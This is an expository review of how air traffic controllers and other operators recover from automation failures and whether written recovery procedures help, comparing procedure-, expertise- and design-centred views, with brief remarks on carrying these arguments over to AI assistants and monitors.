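# Written recovery procedures and human recovery from automation failures

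## How people recover when automation fails, and where a written procedure fits

Automation means having a machine or program do a task that a person used to do or could do. Air traffic controllers use it to turn radar returns into labelled aircraft on a screen, pilots use it to hold course and altitude, and nurses use it to deliver a drug at a steady rate. When one of these systems fails, the people using or supervising it have to notice the failure, keep the operation safe by other means, and get the system working again. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with equipment, call this recovery.

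Organisations often prepare written recovery procedures, which are steps for keeping an operation safe and returning it to normal after equipment or software fails. People who have such a procedure may not recover better than people who don't, because some of the recovery happens before anyone opens the document, and some of it depends on facts that nobody could have written down in advance. The same uncertainty now applies to AI assistants, which advise an operator or do part of the operator's task, and to AI monitors, which watch a process, a person or another AI system and raise an alert when something is wrong.

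### The stages of recovery

Shorrock and Straeter (2004) divided recovery into stages in *Managing System Disturbances in ATM* (air traffic management), written for EUROCONTROL, the European organisation for the safety of air navigation. They combined published research with interviews at four European control centres to produce the Recovery from Automation Failure Tool (RAFT). They intended it for groups who want to predict how controllers and engineers would cope if a new system failed, and they recommended further work to test it. The stages help organise the problem, but they don't include figures on how often people succeed.

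RAFT starts from a technical failure, in which a component stops working properly. Often nobody in the control room notices, because a duplicate takes over. If no duplicate takes over, the failure becomes what Shorrock and Straeter call a functional disturbance, and the controller's part in recovery begins. In a functional disturbance, an automated function that the controller relies on is missing, acts late, gives wrong information, or sends correct information to the wrong person.

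Detection comes first, and it means only realising or suspecting that something is wrong. It is easy when a printer stops producing flight strips (the slips that record each flight's route, height and times). It is much harder when an electronic strip shows believable but false data, which Shorrock and Straeter think may be the more serious fault. This is one kind of silent failure, a failure that gives the operator no signal. The other kind occurs in systems that normally produce no output. For example, a conflict alert, which warns the controller when two aircraft are about to pass too close, stays off both on a quiet day and when it has failed.

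The next stage is called interpretation when controllers do it and diagnosis when engineers do it. Controllers work out what is happening, how dangerous it is, whether they can still use the data and what else may be affected. Engineers find the cause. A controller who decides that the data is bad will usually disregard it and pass the problem on, without needing to know which server failed.

The same division of labour applies when people act on the failure. Mitigation is what operators do to keep the operation safe while the system is down. It usually involves manual reversion, in which people take over a task from the automation. Correction is what engineers do to repair or restart the failed system. Mitigation takes priority and has to begin at once. Correction normally takes longer, although some systems come back in seconds, and engineers sometimes choose to wait because certain faults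 clear by themselves.

Then both groups watch to see whether the remedy worked. If it did not and there is time left, they go back to look for the real cause or try another remedy. If there is no time left, the disturbance becomes an incident. An engineer's fix may also cause a new technical failure, and a controller's workaround may create a new traffic problem. Either one starts part of the sequence again.

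Shorrock and Straeter found that researchers rarely discuss the last stage, the return to automatic operation. This is harder than switching the machine back on, because the repaired system needs data about the current traffic. Shorrock and Straeter cite a prediction by the researcher V. D. Hopkin that controllers who are busy keeping traffic safe by hand may be unable to enter all of it. The centre might then have to stay in the slower manual mode until controllers are less busy.

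People do not always follow this order. In accident and near-miss data cited by Shorrock and Straeter, people sometimes start to mitigate or even correct a problem before or while interpreting it. This is often sensible. For example, a controller who has lost the picture can stop new aircraft from entering the sector without knowing why they lost it. But acting first causes trouble for any written procedure whose first step is to identify the fault.

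In RAFT, a written procedure is part of the context in which people recover from a failure, alongside workload, communication with pilots, training and experience, display design, the state of the individual, teamwork, and logistics such as staffing and spare parts. Each of these is a recovery influencing factor, a feature of the setting that makes recovery easier or harder. Shorrock and Straeter regard procedures as critical. They argue that people without one must improvise from their own understanding of the system, and may do something that a planner with time to think would have ruled out. This argument is plausible but not based on measurement, and they note that few published sources deal with how context affects the handling of system failures.

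### Kinds of written aid

Operators have to choose the right procedure under pressure, so it matters how the procedures are indexed. They choose an event-based procedure by naming the failure, such as "loss of secondary radar" (secondary radar supplies the callsign and height beside each aircraft on the screen). A symptom-based procedure is chosen by what they observe, so they can use it before they know the cause. Shorrock and Straeter give the example of an aircraft that does not move on the screen as the controller instructed. The system may have swapped the labels of two aircraft, or the pilot may have misheard. In either case, the controller can start by asking the pilot to press the button that makes the aircraft identify itself on the radar screen.

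The distinction comes from nuclear power. According to the IAEA, the international nuclear agency, plants generally used to have procedures for the accidents analysed in their safety reports, and these mostly dealt with a single initiating event, the first thing to go wrong. The Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania followed this practice. When staff of the NRC, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, reviewed its emergency procedures, the titles included "Pressurizer System Failure" and "Loss of Reactor Coolant / Reactor Coolant System Pressure". With procedures like these, an operator who sees abnormal pressure must first decide which title describes the plant's condition.

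On 28 March 1979, mechanical malfunctions started a serious accident at Three Mile Island's second reactor. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island concluded that human errors in the response made it much worse. Lochbaum (2016), in *Severe Accident Management Guidelines for Nuclear Plants*, explains that the procedures of the time required workers to diagnose the cause before they could find their steps, and that even a correct diagnosis did not help them much if the equipment named in the steps was out of service.

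The regulator (NRC) then set out in *Task HF4* to make it possible to control upset conditions "without first having to diagnose the specific initiating event". Under the newer approach, operators watch a limited number of critical safety functions, or symptoms that show how well the plant is performing them, and act on whichever has gone wrong. Shorrock and Straeter add a practical reason for the change, which is that people cannot cope with a large number of event-based procedures at once, and picking the wrong one can have serious consequences.

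Relying on symptoms has a weakness too, because different accidents can share them. *Methods for review and evaluation of emergency procedure guidelines*, a technical report on the guidelines that followed the accident, raises this concern but concludes that the new approach could work "in theory". The National Research Council's *Lessons Learned from the Fukushima Nuclear Accident* (2014) describes emergency procedures in US plants as a means for control-room staff to respond to symptoms immediately. But when the core is being damaged or soon will be, operators move to a looser set of guidelines, and engineers in a support centre help them weigh the trade-offs. Plants define the transition points in advance, but deciding that the plant has reached one still takes some judgement.

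The documents of the time do not prove that symptom-based procedures work better. NRC's *Task I.C* records how the regulator ranked upgrading plant procedures against other safety work. The regulator's contractor, PNL, assumed that better procedures would cut the error rate of operations staff by 30%, and calculated that the frequency of core melt in pressurised water reactors (the Three Mile Island type) would therefore fall from 7.8 to 5.6 per 100,000 years of reactor operation. The regulator's staff then assumed that emergency procedures accounted for about three quarters of the benefit. Nobody had measured the 30%, so the case for the change rested on an estimate and a good account of what had gone wrong at Three Mile Island.

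A crisis checklist, also called a cognitive aid in medicine, is a short list of critical steps that a team reads aloud or consults during an emergency. A memory item is a step that the operator must do from memory before opening the written procedure. For example, when the cabin loses pressure, airline pilots put on their oxygen masks before reaching for the checklist.

Air traffic control uses fallback instructions written for particular roles. At one centre that Shorrock and Straeter visited, staff had "fallback briefs" for every fault scenario identified in the centre's risk assessment. Each brief listed the fault's main effects on the operation and the steps for reaching a steady state. Controllers, the watch supervisor and the watch manager each had a different version, because the person talking to aircraft needs different information from the person telephoning the neighbouring centre.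 These briefs are event-based, so the reader has to know which fault has occurred before using them.

### An example: an en-route centre loses its radar picture

An en-route centre handles aircraft between airports, mostly at cruising height. It divides its airspace into sectors, each with a small team of controllers. Suppose that on a busy afternoon all the radar displays stop updating. The case below combines details from Shorrock and Straeter's accounts of several centres.

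When the displays at one centre freeze, a yellow cross appears over each of them, so controllers detect the failure almost instantly, without a written procedure. The cross matters a great deal because a frozen picture still shows aircraft in believable places. Without the cross, a controller would have to notice that none of the aircraft had moved.

Next the controllers need to find out whether the problem affects one screen, one sector or the whole room, so they ask their neighbours. The supervisor calls system control, the engineers who look after the equipment. A procedure can list whom to call and in what order. It can also help with an ambiguous display. The yellow cross may mean that the centre has lost all its radars, or only the computer that merges several radars into one picture. If only that computer has failed, each controller can select a single radar and get a picture back,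 probably with poorer coverage and without the conflict alert. Under a symptom-based instruction, a controller who saw the cross would select a single radar and, if no picture returned, treat the failure as a total loss. The controller would not need to know beforehand which failure had occurred.

If no picture returns, controllers restrict the flow of new traffic and hand existing traffic to adjacent centres as fast as they can. They use procedural separation for the remaining aircraft, keeping them apart by the routes, heights and times recorded on the flight strips. They may also use an emergency vertical separation of 500 feet instead of the usual 1,000, which gives them more levels to put aircraft on.

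A document is most useful here. It can state the 500-foot rule and the conditions for using it. It can also set the traffic limit, which may be zero for a major failure, and name the person who imposes it. It can list telephone numbers too. When one centre lost sixty communication lines, supervisors had to give controllers the airports' direct numbers, because the controllers' telephones had always dialled them at the press of a button. Planners can also settle some of the flying before a failure. When Sydney's air traffic control system lost power on a busy evening in July 2000, the fallback included holding patterns (the circuits that waiting aircraft fly) planned in advance.

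A written procedure can't describe the current traffic, because it was finished weeks or years earlier. The controller needs to know where thirty aircraft are now, which of them are converging and which to call first. That knowledge has to come from the controller's memory, the strips and the pilots' reports. Shorrock and Straeter describe a simulation by Low and Donohoe (2001), who took the radar away from controllers on two London sectors during emergency training exercises with medium to high traffic. At first the controllers scanned the blank screen much as they had scanned the live one. As the failure went on, their knowledge of where the aircraft were got worse, but the rest of what they knew about the traffic held up. A controller who has mostly been supervising automation may start in a poorer position, having lost track of the situation the system was handling (being "out of the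 loop") and being out of practice at working by hand.

Engineers handle the correction in another room. They find the fault and restart or replace something, and may have their own procedures for this. The controllers need little from them except an estimate of how long it will take.

When the traffic picture returns to the screen, the engineers check that the system is stable, and the controllers check that the aircraft positions shown match the flight strips and the pilots' reports. A procedure can specify how long to keep checking and who declares the recovery complete. Otherwise, individuals decide for themselves how long to check.

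Returning to normal may require cutting traffic, at least for a while. Shorrock and Straeter describe one centre where moving from handwritten strips back to electronic ones adds so much work that the centre may have to cut traffic below the level it had been handling by hand, sometimes to zero. Full recovery may have to wait until late at night. Their evidence concerns a failure of flight data, not radar, but the difficulty probably carries over. A document can supply the order of these steps and the rates at which to let traffic back in, but watch managers have to observe the controllers on duty to judge whether they can take the next increase.

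### How researchers measure recovery

Judging whether a procedure helps requires deciding what counts as a better recovery. Here are the common measures, applied to the radar example.

| Measure | What the researcher records | In the radar example |
|---|---|---|
| Time to detect | From the failure to the first sign that someone has noticed | From the freeze to the first call to the supervisor |
| Time to a safe state | From the failure to the point where the situation has stopped getting worse | Until every aircraft has procedural separation |
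| Share of critical steps done | Steps completed, divided by the steps on an expert's list | Flow restricted, neighbours called, separation rule applied |
| Errors | Wrong actions and omissions | Two aircraft cleared to the same level |
| Final outcome | What happened in the end | Aircraft too close together, or none |

EUROCONTROL's own safety assessment method adds exposure, which has two parts: how long the hazard exists and how many aircraft are exposed to it.

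These measures can give different results for the same event, partly because people differ on when a recovery ends. In January 1999, the power failed for less than a second at the Seattle en-route centre during a routine test. The radar displays took between 45 and 75 minutes to come back, depending on the sector, so correcting the failure took about an hour. Controllers mitigated it within a few minutes by using an emergency radio and paper strips to restore a limited service. Shorrock and Straeter note more generally that a recovery may succeed for the engineer and not for the controller, or the other way round.

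People care most about the final outcome, but it is a poor guide to how well anyone performed. One of the centres in the EUROCONTROL study lost all radar for a hundred seconds in the early hours. The service did not suffer, nobody restricted traffic and nobody filed an incident report. There were so few aircraft about that a slow or muddled response might have ended just as well, and at a busy hour even a good response might not have been enough. Bad outcomes are also rare, so comparing accident counts with and without a procedure would need a very large number of failures to show anything.

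The share of steps completed is easier to count, and simulator studies can collect it in an afternoon. But a team that completes every step of a procedure that does not fit the failure would still get a perfect score. Reading also takes time, so a team with a document may complete more steps yet reach a safe state later than a team that acted on the two or three most important ones. Error counts have a similar flaw, because a team that does very little has few chances to make a mistake, even as the aircraft continue to converge.

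Another problem arises when the researcher's list of critical steps closely matches the checklist being tested, because the group with the checklist has been given most of the steps it will be scored on. A higher score shows that people read the checklist and followed it, which is useful to know because people under stress often do neither. It shows that the patient, reactor or aircraft was safer only if there is separate evidence that those steps are the ones that matter.

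## Three views of what makes recovery succeed

Researchers disagree about what successful recovery mostly depends on. Some say it depends on written procedures (the procedure view), others on the expertise of the people on duty (the expertise view), and others on decisions designers made years earlier about what to automate and what to leave to people (the design view).

Few people hold only one of these views. Steven Shorrock co-wrote the EUROCONTROL report that treats procedures as critical. Eighteen years later he edited *Handling Surprises* (2022), an issue of EUROCONTROL's human factors magazine *HindSight*, and warned in his editorial that people overestimate how closely future work will follow their plans. The views are still worth separating because an organisation would spend its money differently depending on which one it believed.

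### The procedure view

Supporters of written procedures argue that without them, recovery depends on each controller's judgement, which varies with experience. At one centre that Shorrock and Straeter visited, controllers had no training in system failures, and most would have used their best judgement. At two of the four centres, only the older controllers had learned to separate aircraft without radar. If the radar failed there, two controllers at neighbouring desks might try different remedies, and neither could be sure what the other was doing. With a shared document, both would follow the same plan, and their supervisor would know what it was.

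Doctors who advocate crisis checklists also argue that people under stress forget steps they know well, and that each kind of emergency is so rare that people get little practice at recalling what to do. If one team member reads the list aloud, nobody has to remember the steps, and everyone hears which one comes next.

Planners can also discover dangers that nobody on duty would have time to work out. At one of the EUROCONTROL centres, staff realised that a component could flood a local network with error messages even if it had not completely failed. This could disable forty adjacent workstations, and the engineers would receive a single warning that they might miss among others. The centre dealt with this hazard in advance. Where engineers cannot remove a hazard, they can use a written procedure to pass on what they know about it to the controllers who will have to handle it.

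Accident records also seem to support the procedure view. In 1987, Lautman and Gallimore reported to an aircraft manufacturer that pilots' departures from basic procedure were a primary factor in almost 100 accidents. But Dekker (2003), in *Failure to adapt or adaptations that fail*, objects that findings like this come only from accidents. Pilots may depart from procedure just as often on flights that end safely, in which case the departures would not explain the accidents.

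Shorrock and Straeter want procedures to be comprehensive, accurate, realistic, easy to use, within reach and linked to training. These conditions are sensible, but they make the procedure view harder to test, because whenever a procedure fails to help, a supporter can reply that it was not a good one. Staff also have to use the document as its designers intended. The World Health Organization designed a surgical checklist in 2006 to make sure that teams carry out critical tasks and prepare properly before operating. Suzette Woodward, whom Shorrock quotes in HindSight, found that many senior surgeons were unconvinced and that the checklist had become an administrative task.

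### The expertise view

Dekker argues that applying a procedure takes skill, because its author cannot specify every circumstance in which people should or should not use it. He borrows the idea that a written plan is a resource for action from Lucy Suchman's 1987 work. People use the plan to organise what they do but still have to decide how it applies to each case.

His example is the checklist that airline pilots run before landing. Most of its items are mechanical, such as lowering the wheels, and a computer could do them in a fixed order. No airliner fully automates the list, because approaches differ in timing, workload and priorities, and someone has to judge when to do each item. Andrew Hale and David Borys later structured their review of research on safety rules around a similar contrast. They distinguished rules that managers impose and staff obey from rules that skilled staff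 adapt.

Judgement matters most when the procedure does not seem to fit. Dekker follows David Woods and Lawrence Shattuck in describing this as a double bind. Operators who keep to the steps may fail to adapt when they need to, but those who depart from them may make things worse, because they don't know everything about the situation or how their plan will turn out. Afterwards, people blame the first group for being inflexible and the second for breaking the rules.

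A 1998 crash near Halifax, Nova Scotia, shows how this can happen. The crew of a large passenger aircraft smelled burning and soon reported smoke in the cockpit. The co-pilot suggested descending quickly and dumping fuel early to make the aircraft light enough to land. The captain told him not to descend too fast, insisted on going through the checklists for smoke and fire, and put off the decision about fuel. The fire grew until the aircraft was uncontrollable, and all 229 people on board died. Dekker argues that the crew could not tell how badly damaged the aircraft was or how much time they had, and that civil aviation had mostly taught pilots to stick with procedures. He doesn't claim that the co-pilot's plan would have saved them.

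Dekker therefore thinks stricter enforcement can do harm, because staff under pressure to comply will wait for more evidence before departing from the steps, which uses up time. He also warns that leaving people to improvise without preparation would lead to more failed adaptations. He wants organisations to find out why everyday practice differs from the written procedure, and to train people to judge when and how to adapt.

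Woods, who has studied surprises in aviation, medicine and spaceflight for four decades, gives another reason to doubt fixed sequences of steps. He told HindSight that acting early can help people diagnose the problem. A pilot whose engine is losing power acts to keep the aircraft flying, and the aircraft's response helps the pilot work out what is wrong. Woods adds that skilled people adapt so smoothly that their managers often don't notice the difficulty. An organisation may then take its good record for granted and cut the experienced staff who produced it.

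Supporters of the expertise view can point to flight QF32. An engine exploded four minutes after take-off, and the damage affected 21 of the aircraft's 22 systems. Within a few minutes the crew had to deal with more than 100 electronic checklists. Before landing, Captain Richard de Crespigny tested how the damaged aircraft handled and how slowly it could safely fly. He had learned this check in the air force, and neither Airbus nor the airline had put it in a manual.

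Dekker also cites aircraft carriers, whose crews wrote down little of what they did and still had a remarkable safety record. This comparison is weaker for recovery than for normal work, because carrier crews practise their dangerous work constantly, while a controller may go years without losing the radar. Dekker admits that researchers don't yet know how to train people to adapt well, so the expertise view doesn't fully explain how an organisation can develop the expertise it needs.

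Its supporters do not want to abolish procedures. A white paper on these ideas (NHS England, 2015) recommended keeping many existing safety methods while also studying how everyday work goes right.

### The design view

*Ironies of Automation* (Bainbridge, 1983) made the classic case for the design view. Designers may automate a process because they think its operators are unreliable, but they leave those operators the tasks they could not work out how to automate. These often include taking over when the automation fails.

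Supervising does not prepare people for this. Bainbridge describes how an experienced operator brings an industrial process smoothly to a new level with very few actions, while an inexperienced one makes it swing above and below the target. Manual skill fades without use, so an experienced operator who has spent enough time watching the automation may perform like an inexperienced one. Operators also forget how the process behaves, because people learn this by acting and seeing the results.

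A supervisor also lacks a detailed picture of what the process is doing now. Manual operators sometimes came into the control room 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get a feel for the process. A supervisor who has to take over at once must make decisions with very little information. The takeover probably also requires more skill than usual, because something has gone wrong and the process may need unusual actions.

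Automation can also hide a failure by compensating for it until the problem is beyond control, so Bainbridge wanted automatic systems to fail obviously. She doubted that written procedures were enough on their own. Because procedures cannot cover every possibility, organisations expect operators to fill in the gaps. She found it ironic to train operators to follow instructions and then depend on them to use their intelligence.

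Better equipment does not seem to have removed the problem. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30*, a review of three fields that depend heavily on technology, concluded that systems had become faster and more reliable but the ironies remained.

The National Research Council's *The Future of Air Traffic Control* (1998) applied similar reasoning to controllers. The psychologist Christopher Wickens was the first of the National Research Council report's four editors. The panel behind it compared the time available after a failure with the time that controllers need to make the traffic safe:

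margin = time available − time needed

Automation can reduce the margin by letting a centre handle aircraft closer together, which gives controllers less time before two aircraft come into conflict. It can also leave controllers out of practice and less aware of the traffic, so that they need longer to respond. Suppose controllers have 120 seconds and need 80, a margin of 40. If new automation cuts the time available to 90 seconds and raises the time needed to 100, they are 10 seconds short, even though the written procedure has not changed.

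Those numbers are only an illustration, and the panel called its own curve for the time needed "plausible, but hypothetical". It also recognised that some automation could help. Software that combines information into a clearer picture may improve a controller's awareness, and software that spreads traffic more evenly may add capacity without bringing aircraft closer together.

People who hold the design view want to change the system itself. Bainbridge suggested that operators control the process by hand for a short period in each shift, or practise on a simulator if that is impractical. For failures that develop within seconds, she wanted a reliable automatic response. If engineers could not provide one and the consequences of failure were unacceptable, she thought they should not build the process. The National Research Council panel recommended that designers who plan to automate a high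 proportion of decisions consider adaptable automation, which lets users choose how much the system does.

Much of this advice comes too late for a centre that already has its automation, but such a centre can still gain time by reducing traffic. *Flight to the Future* (National Research Council, 1997) notes that controllers keep aircraft safe during equipment failures by having fewer of them in the air. The design view explains why the time available for recovery may be short, but a procedure that orders a traffic reduction can extend it.

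### What they agree on

Shorrock and Straeter, Dekker, and Bainbridge all want more training, but they differ on what people should practise. Shorrock and Straeter want training linked to the procedures, partly because controllers at centres that had procedures were not always familiar with them. Dekker wants people to practise judging when a procedure no longer fits. Bainbridge wants them to keep up their manual skills and their understanding of the process. She concluded that the most successful automated systems may need the greatest investment in training, because their operators rarely have to intervene.

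This agreement makes the evidence harder to interpret. An organisation that introduces a procedure often trains its staff at the same time, so if recovery then improves, the training may be the cause. In a fair test, two groups would receive the same training and only one would receive the document.

The procedure and expertise views also overlap in practice, since a good procedure may record what experts already do. During large outages and other very busy periods, controllers often fall back on informal teams, leaders and procedures. The National Research Council panel recommended studying these to improve the formal ones.

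In *The ironies of 'human factors'*, Hollnagel and Dekker (2024) use Bainbridge's term "irony" for any solution that makes a problem worse, and they apply it to training and procedures as well as to design and automation. If they are right, adding more training, or more of any other remedy, could do harm.

### Four questions that divide them

The three views lead to different expectations about failures that the procedure describes. If the procedure view is right, a team with the procedure should recover better, and more consistently, than an equally trained team without it. Supporters of the expertise view can accept that the procedure has some benefit but would expect experience to matter more. Supporters of the design view would expect the largest difference between people who have been doing the task and people who have only been supervising it. The most direct evidence comes from trials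 of crisis checklists.

Unforeseen failures are harder for written procedures to handle, but a procedure can still work if its writers foresaw the effect of a failure and not its cause. The 1998 panel gave the example of a construction worker who cut the power supply to New York's approach control centre with a digger, and doubted that any analyst could have predicted this. Controllers can still follow a procedure for losing power without knowing about the digger. Recovery is more difficult when the effects are new as well, or when several occur together, as they did on QF32. Supporters of symptom-based procedures hope to cover many of these cases too, while Dekker and Woods expect people to need skills that no document contains.

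Views also differ on whether people can notice a failure, find the right page and read it in time, when the situation may be getting worse. Those who emphasize procedures offer memory items, which are steps people learn by heart, as one answer. Those who emphasize design argue that the delay begins much earlier. Experiments on levels of automation test this claim by varying how much of a task people still do themselves.

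It is also uncertain how far any of these arguments carries over to AI. An AI assistant's wrong answer may be a silent failure, which leaves the user with no symptom to look up. Bainbridge made a related point in 1983, that if an organisation uses a computer because human judgement is not good enough for a decision, the person checking the computer has no good way to tell which of its decisions to accept. AI monitors add another layer of automation, and Shorrock and Straeter argued that giving a person the job of watching a machine that watches the automation takes them even further from the process. *AI and the ironies of automation*, a practitioner's blog post, extends Bainbridge's argument by analogy to people who supervise AI agents doing office work. Finding out how far the arguments carry over still requires measurements of people recovering from AI failures.

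Here are results that would count against each view.

| Question | Against the procedure view | Against the expertise view | Against the design view |
|---|---|---|---|
| Known failures | Equally trained teams recover just as well without the document | Novices with the document match experts without it | With the document, people who were supervising recover as well as people who were working by hand |
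| Unforeseen failures | People with a procedure do worse, because they follow steps that do not fit | Experts follow unsuitable steps as often as novices, or adapt them no more successfully | People who are out of practice adapt as well as people who do the task every day |
| Reaching the procedure in time | Most of the harm happens before anyone could open the document, and memory items do not prevent it | Experts notice failures and begin to act no sooner than novices | People notice and take over equally fast however much the automation was doing |
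| Transfer to AI | Written steps do not help people recover from an AI system's failures | People who know the task well correct the AI system's errors no better than people who do not | Recovery is the same whether people kept doing part of the task or handed it all to the AI system |

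## Evidence from air traffic control

Researchers have interviewed air traffic controllers about equipment failures, simulated a few of these failures, and scored how favourable the conditions for recovery are. Investigators have examined real outages. None of these researchers or investigators report having compared controllers who had a written procedure with those who did not.

The case for procedures in air traffic control must therefore be inferred from indirect evidence. The interviews show whether controllers had procedures and knew them, the simulations show what controllers lose track of when equipment fails, and the outage reports show what kept aircraft apart. Together, they make some possible benefits of a procedure more plausible than others.

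### Procedures that controllers lacked or did not know

For their 2004 report, Shorrock and Straeter drew on interviews with 31 people, but set aside the one with a military controller to make the rest easier to compare. They count four centres in the executive summary and the table of interviewees, but three in the abstract and the conclusions. The difference may come from a small control tower that supplied only one interviewee, while the other centres supplied fifteen, nine and six.

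Only nine of the 31 interviewees were working as controllers, including the military controller. Fourteen worked in engineering, and the rest were supervisors, managers and investigators on the control side. The interviews are a good source of examples, but they can't show how common any problem was across Europe.

All the centres had procedures for aircraft emergencies, but only two had procedures for failures of the air traffic control system itself. One was the centre with the fallback briefs. The other had a checklist at every workstation on how to use the backup system. Checklists like this cover only how to operate the equipment, so a controller could follow one perfectly while too many aircraft entered the sector.

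According to Shorrock and Straeter, staff had used some of the procedures successfully and constantly reviewed them. This testimony is the closest their report comes to direct evidence that procedures help. They don't say how often staff had used the procedures, what counted as success, or how similar failures had gone without them. Some controllers at a centre with no such procedures thought checklists would be useful. They were familiar with checklists because they already had them for aircraft emergencies, fires and bomb threats, but they had not tried one for a system failure.

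Comparing centres that had written procedures with those that did not would not establish whether the procedures helped, because the centres also differed in size, equipment and training. Any of these could explain a difference in how well staff recovered. Final outcomes may also not have differed between centres. Controllers told the interviewers that no system failure had led to a loss of separation, in which aircraft come closer together than the rules allow. Shorrock and Straeter considered this significant but warned that it did not guarantee the same in future.

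Controllers at the two centres who did not know their procedures well may have had no refresher training. If someone needed to check a procedure during a failure, support staff would do it. This is sensible because a controller who is talking to twenty aircraft has little time to read. But the controller then receives the procedure as a spoken instruction, and the supervisor or assistant has to choose the right one.

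In EUROCONTROL's *HindSight 20* (2014), the magazine's editor, Tzvetomir Blajev, recalled a summer afternoon a few weeks after he qualified as an en-route controller. The old radar did not cover part of his sector over the sea. Storms were pushing aircraft off their planned routes, and a military exercise had closed some of the airspace. He felt he was losing his mental picture of the traffic. His supervisor sent a colleague to sit behind him and look for conflicts he had missed, then told him to keep climbs and descents to a minimum. He gradually regained control. The problem was overload rather than a system failure, but a planner could write the instruction to limit climbs and descents in advance, for a supervisor to read out.

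Several interviewees worried more about practice than about documents. At one centre, controllers had refresher training for aircraft emergencies but not for system failures, although they used the backup telephone system twice a month. At two others, new controllers practised handling a loss of radar during initial training and again each year. Staff at another had little chance to rehearse failures in a simulator, even those for which they had a procedure. Many controllers at one centre had never learned to work with primary radar alone, which shows an aircraft's echo without its callsign or height.

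The equipment was reliable, and serious failures were so rare that controllers had little experience of recovering from them. Some older controllers thought their younger colleagues trusted new equipment too much. Interviewees at one centre said there were just enough people to cover the working positions, so managers found it hard to release anyone for simulator training.

Frank Brenner, EUROCONTROL's director general and a former controller, also called for clear procedures and, "crucially", for practice of the underlying skills. He was writing in EUROCONTROL's magazine in a year when fire and flood had both affected control centres. Ranking practice above procedures was his judgement as an experienced manager, and he offered no measurements to support it.

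### What planners can settle before a failure

Interviewees also described decisions their centres had made in advance, some of which would be hard to make well during a failure. Several concern the loss of flight data processing, the system that produces flight strips and lets sectors coordinate electronically. At one centre, staff notify their neighbours, and flow managers stop accepting new traffic from outside. One centre recalls all staff to the control room. Controllers there may work in pairs, with one talking to the aircraft while the other writes strips and coordinates with other sectors.

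One centre also has a time limit. If the system has not recovered six minutes after the first sign of trouble, the centre declares manual operations, and planning controllers stop relying on electronic coordination. This looks like a good use of a written procedure. Some systems recover within seconds, so staff have a reason to wait, and without a limit they may keep waiting because nobody has decided to stop. The people who set the limit could weigh the drawbacks of switching too early against those of switching too late while they had no aircraft to manage. Shorrock and Straeter give no data on whether six minutes is the right limit.

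Returning to the main radio system is another example. When one centre loses its voice system, controllers use backup radios on a limited number of frequencies. Once engineers repair the main system, everyone in the control room has to switch back together, because the main transmitters may interfere with the backup receivers. A controller using their own judgement might switch back as soon as possible and disrupt a colleague's frequency. Nobody can see this danger from a single desk, so a written rule is clearly better here than even a skilled controller's common sense.

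Equipment design can sometimes provide a fallback faster than a written procedure can. At one centre, the sector assistant's display always takes its picture from a single radar. If the computer that combines data from several radars fails, the controllers can look at that display immediately, without needing an instruction to make it available, while they select a single radar for their own screens.

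These arrangements also have weak points. Interviewees warned that backup equipment may be out of order too, so a procedure that sends controllers to a backup radio is reliable only if someone has tested the radio. A controller at one centre complained about the official route for reporting faults, which went through the supervisor and the system manager before reaching the technician. Writing this slow route into a procedure would make reporting consistent but not faster.

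Centres also need to learn from failures to keep their procedures useful. Some staff said they handled infrequent problems ad hoc until somebody devised a procedure. At one centre, a controller said that nobody told controllers what happened to the reports they filed, and that engineers or managers closed many of them with the comment "problem not found". If nobody finds the cause of a failure, the people writing a procedure may have only its symptoms to work from.

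### What controllers lost in simulated failures

Low and Donohoe's simulations lasted three days and covered sectors that handle aircraft arriving at and leaving the London airports. Shorrock and Straeter call the work a rare study of recovery in air traffic management. The researchers simulated the loss of the whole radar picture, and also a failure that removed only the secondary radar codes, and with them the callsigns and heights.

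The researchers tracked the controllers' eye movements and used the Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique. This method usually involves pausing a simulation, hiding the displays and asking people what they remember, then comparing their answers with what was happening.

When the codes failed, controllers searched the screen more slowly. Their attention also seemed to narrow, as they looked mostly at the areas around Heathrow and Gatwick and hardly at all at the rest. When the codes came back, they searched more and faster than before the failure. They may have been checking that each label had returned to the right aircraft, but the summary gives no reason. When the full radar picture came back, they searched no differently than before.

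These results suggest that a procedure could usefully include a reminder to check the quieter parts of the sector, which controllers seem to neglect, and a step for recording aircraft positions early. Controllers' knowledge of positions fades during a failure, so a written record from the first minute would probably be better than recall in the tenth. Both suggestions are inferences, because Low and Donohoe measured attention and awareness, and the summary contains no results on whether a document improved either.

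Shorrock and Straeter also do not report how long it took to reach a safe state or how many aircraft came too close together, so their study does not show how well the traffic fared. Low and Donohoe used emergency training exercises, so the controllers probably expected something to go wrong and were better prepared than they would be during ordinary work.

Another experiment came closer to the kind of comparison needed to test procedures. Thackray and Touchstone (1989), also summarised by Shorrock and Straeter, had students watch a simulated radar display for two hours. Only some of the students had automated warnings of conflicts between aircraft, and these warnings failed twice, once early and once late. The researchers expected the students with warnings to become complacent and miss more conflicts, but both groups detected conflicts equally well.

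Singh and colleagues later objected that the students had only one task, whereas controllers usually have several. The students were also not controllers, and the experiment tested whether they noticed a conflict, not how they recovered from it. Researchers could still use the same design to test a written procedure.

### Scoring the conditions for recovery

Researchers at Imperial College London and EUROCONTROL tried to describe the whole setting in which a controller recovers from a failure, rather than testing one aid at a time. They drew on human reliability assessment, a family of methods for estimating how likely people are to make errors in a given task. These methods came to emphasize context more, because how well a person performs the same task can depend on the setting.

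In *Recovery from equipment failures in ATC*, Subotic, Ochieng and Straeter (2007) reviewed contextual factors identified in several industries and interviewed controllers to choose the factors that matter when air traffic control equipment fails. They intended analysts to use the list with a suitable method for studying how a controller performs during recovery. The list alone could help a centre notice a factor it had overlooked, but it would not show how much each factor matters.

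Subotic, Schuster and colleagues (2014), in *Controller recovery from equipment failures in air traffic control*, defined the recovery context by 20 recovery influencing factors and combined these into a number, the Recovery Context Indicator. They validated the method through a series of simulation exercises at one centre and concluded that it was useful for assessing ways to improve recovery. The method could be used to assess a new procedure, for example.

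The abstract of the 2014 paper contains no formula, worked value, number of controllers or separate result for procedures. It therefore supports the claim that the method held up in a test at one centre, but not that procedures improve recovery by any specific amount.

With any indicator of this kind, how helpful a procedure appears also depends on the weight analysts give it. Suppose an indicator is the average of 20 factors, each scored from 0 (poor) to 1 (good), and one of them is whether the centre has a suitable procedure. Introducing one would raise the indicator by 1/20, or 0.05. If the analysts decided that procedures matter three times as much as each of the other factors, the same change would raise the indicator by 3/22, or about 0.14, although nothing about the controllers differs between the two calculations.

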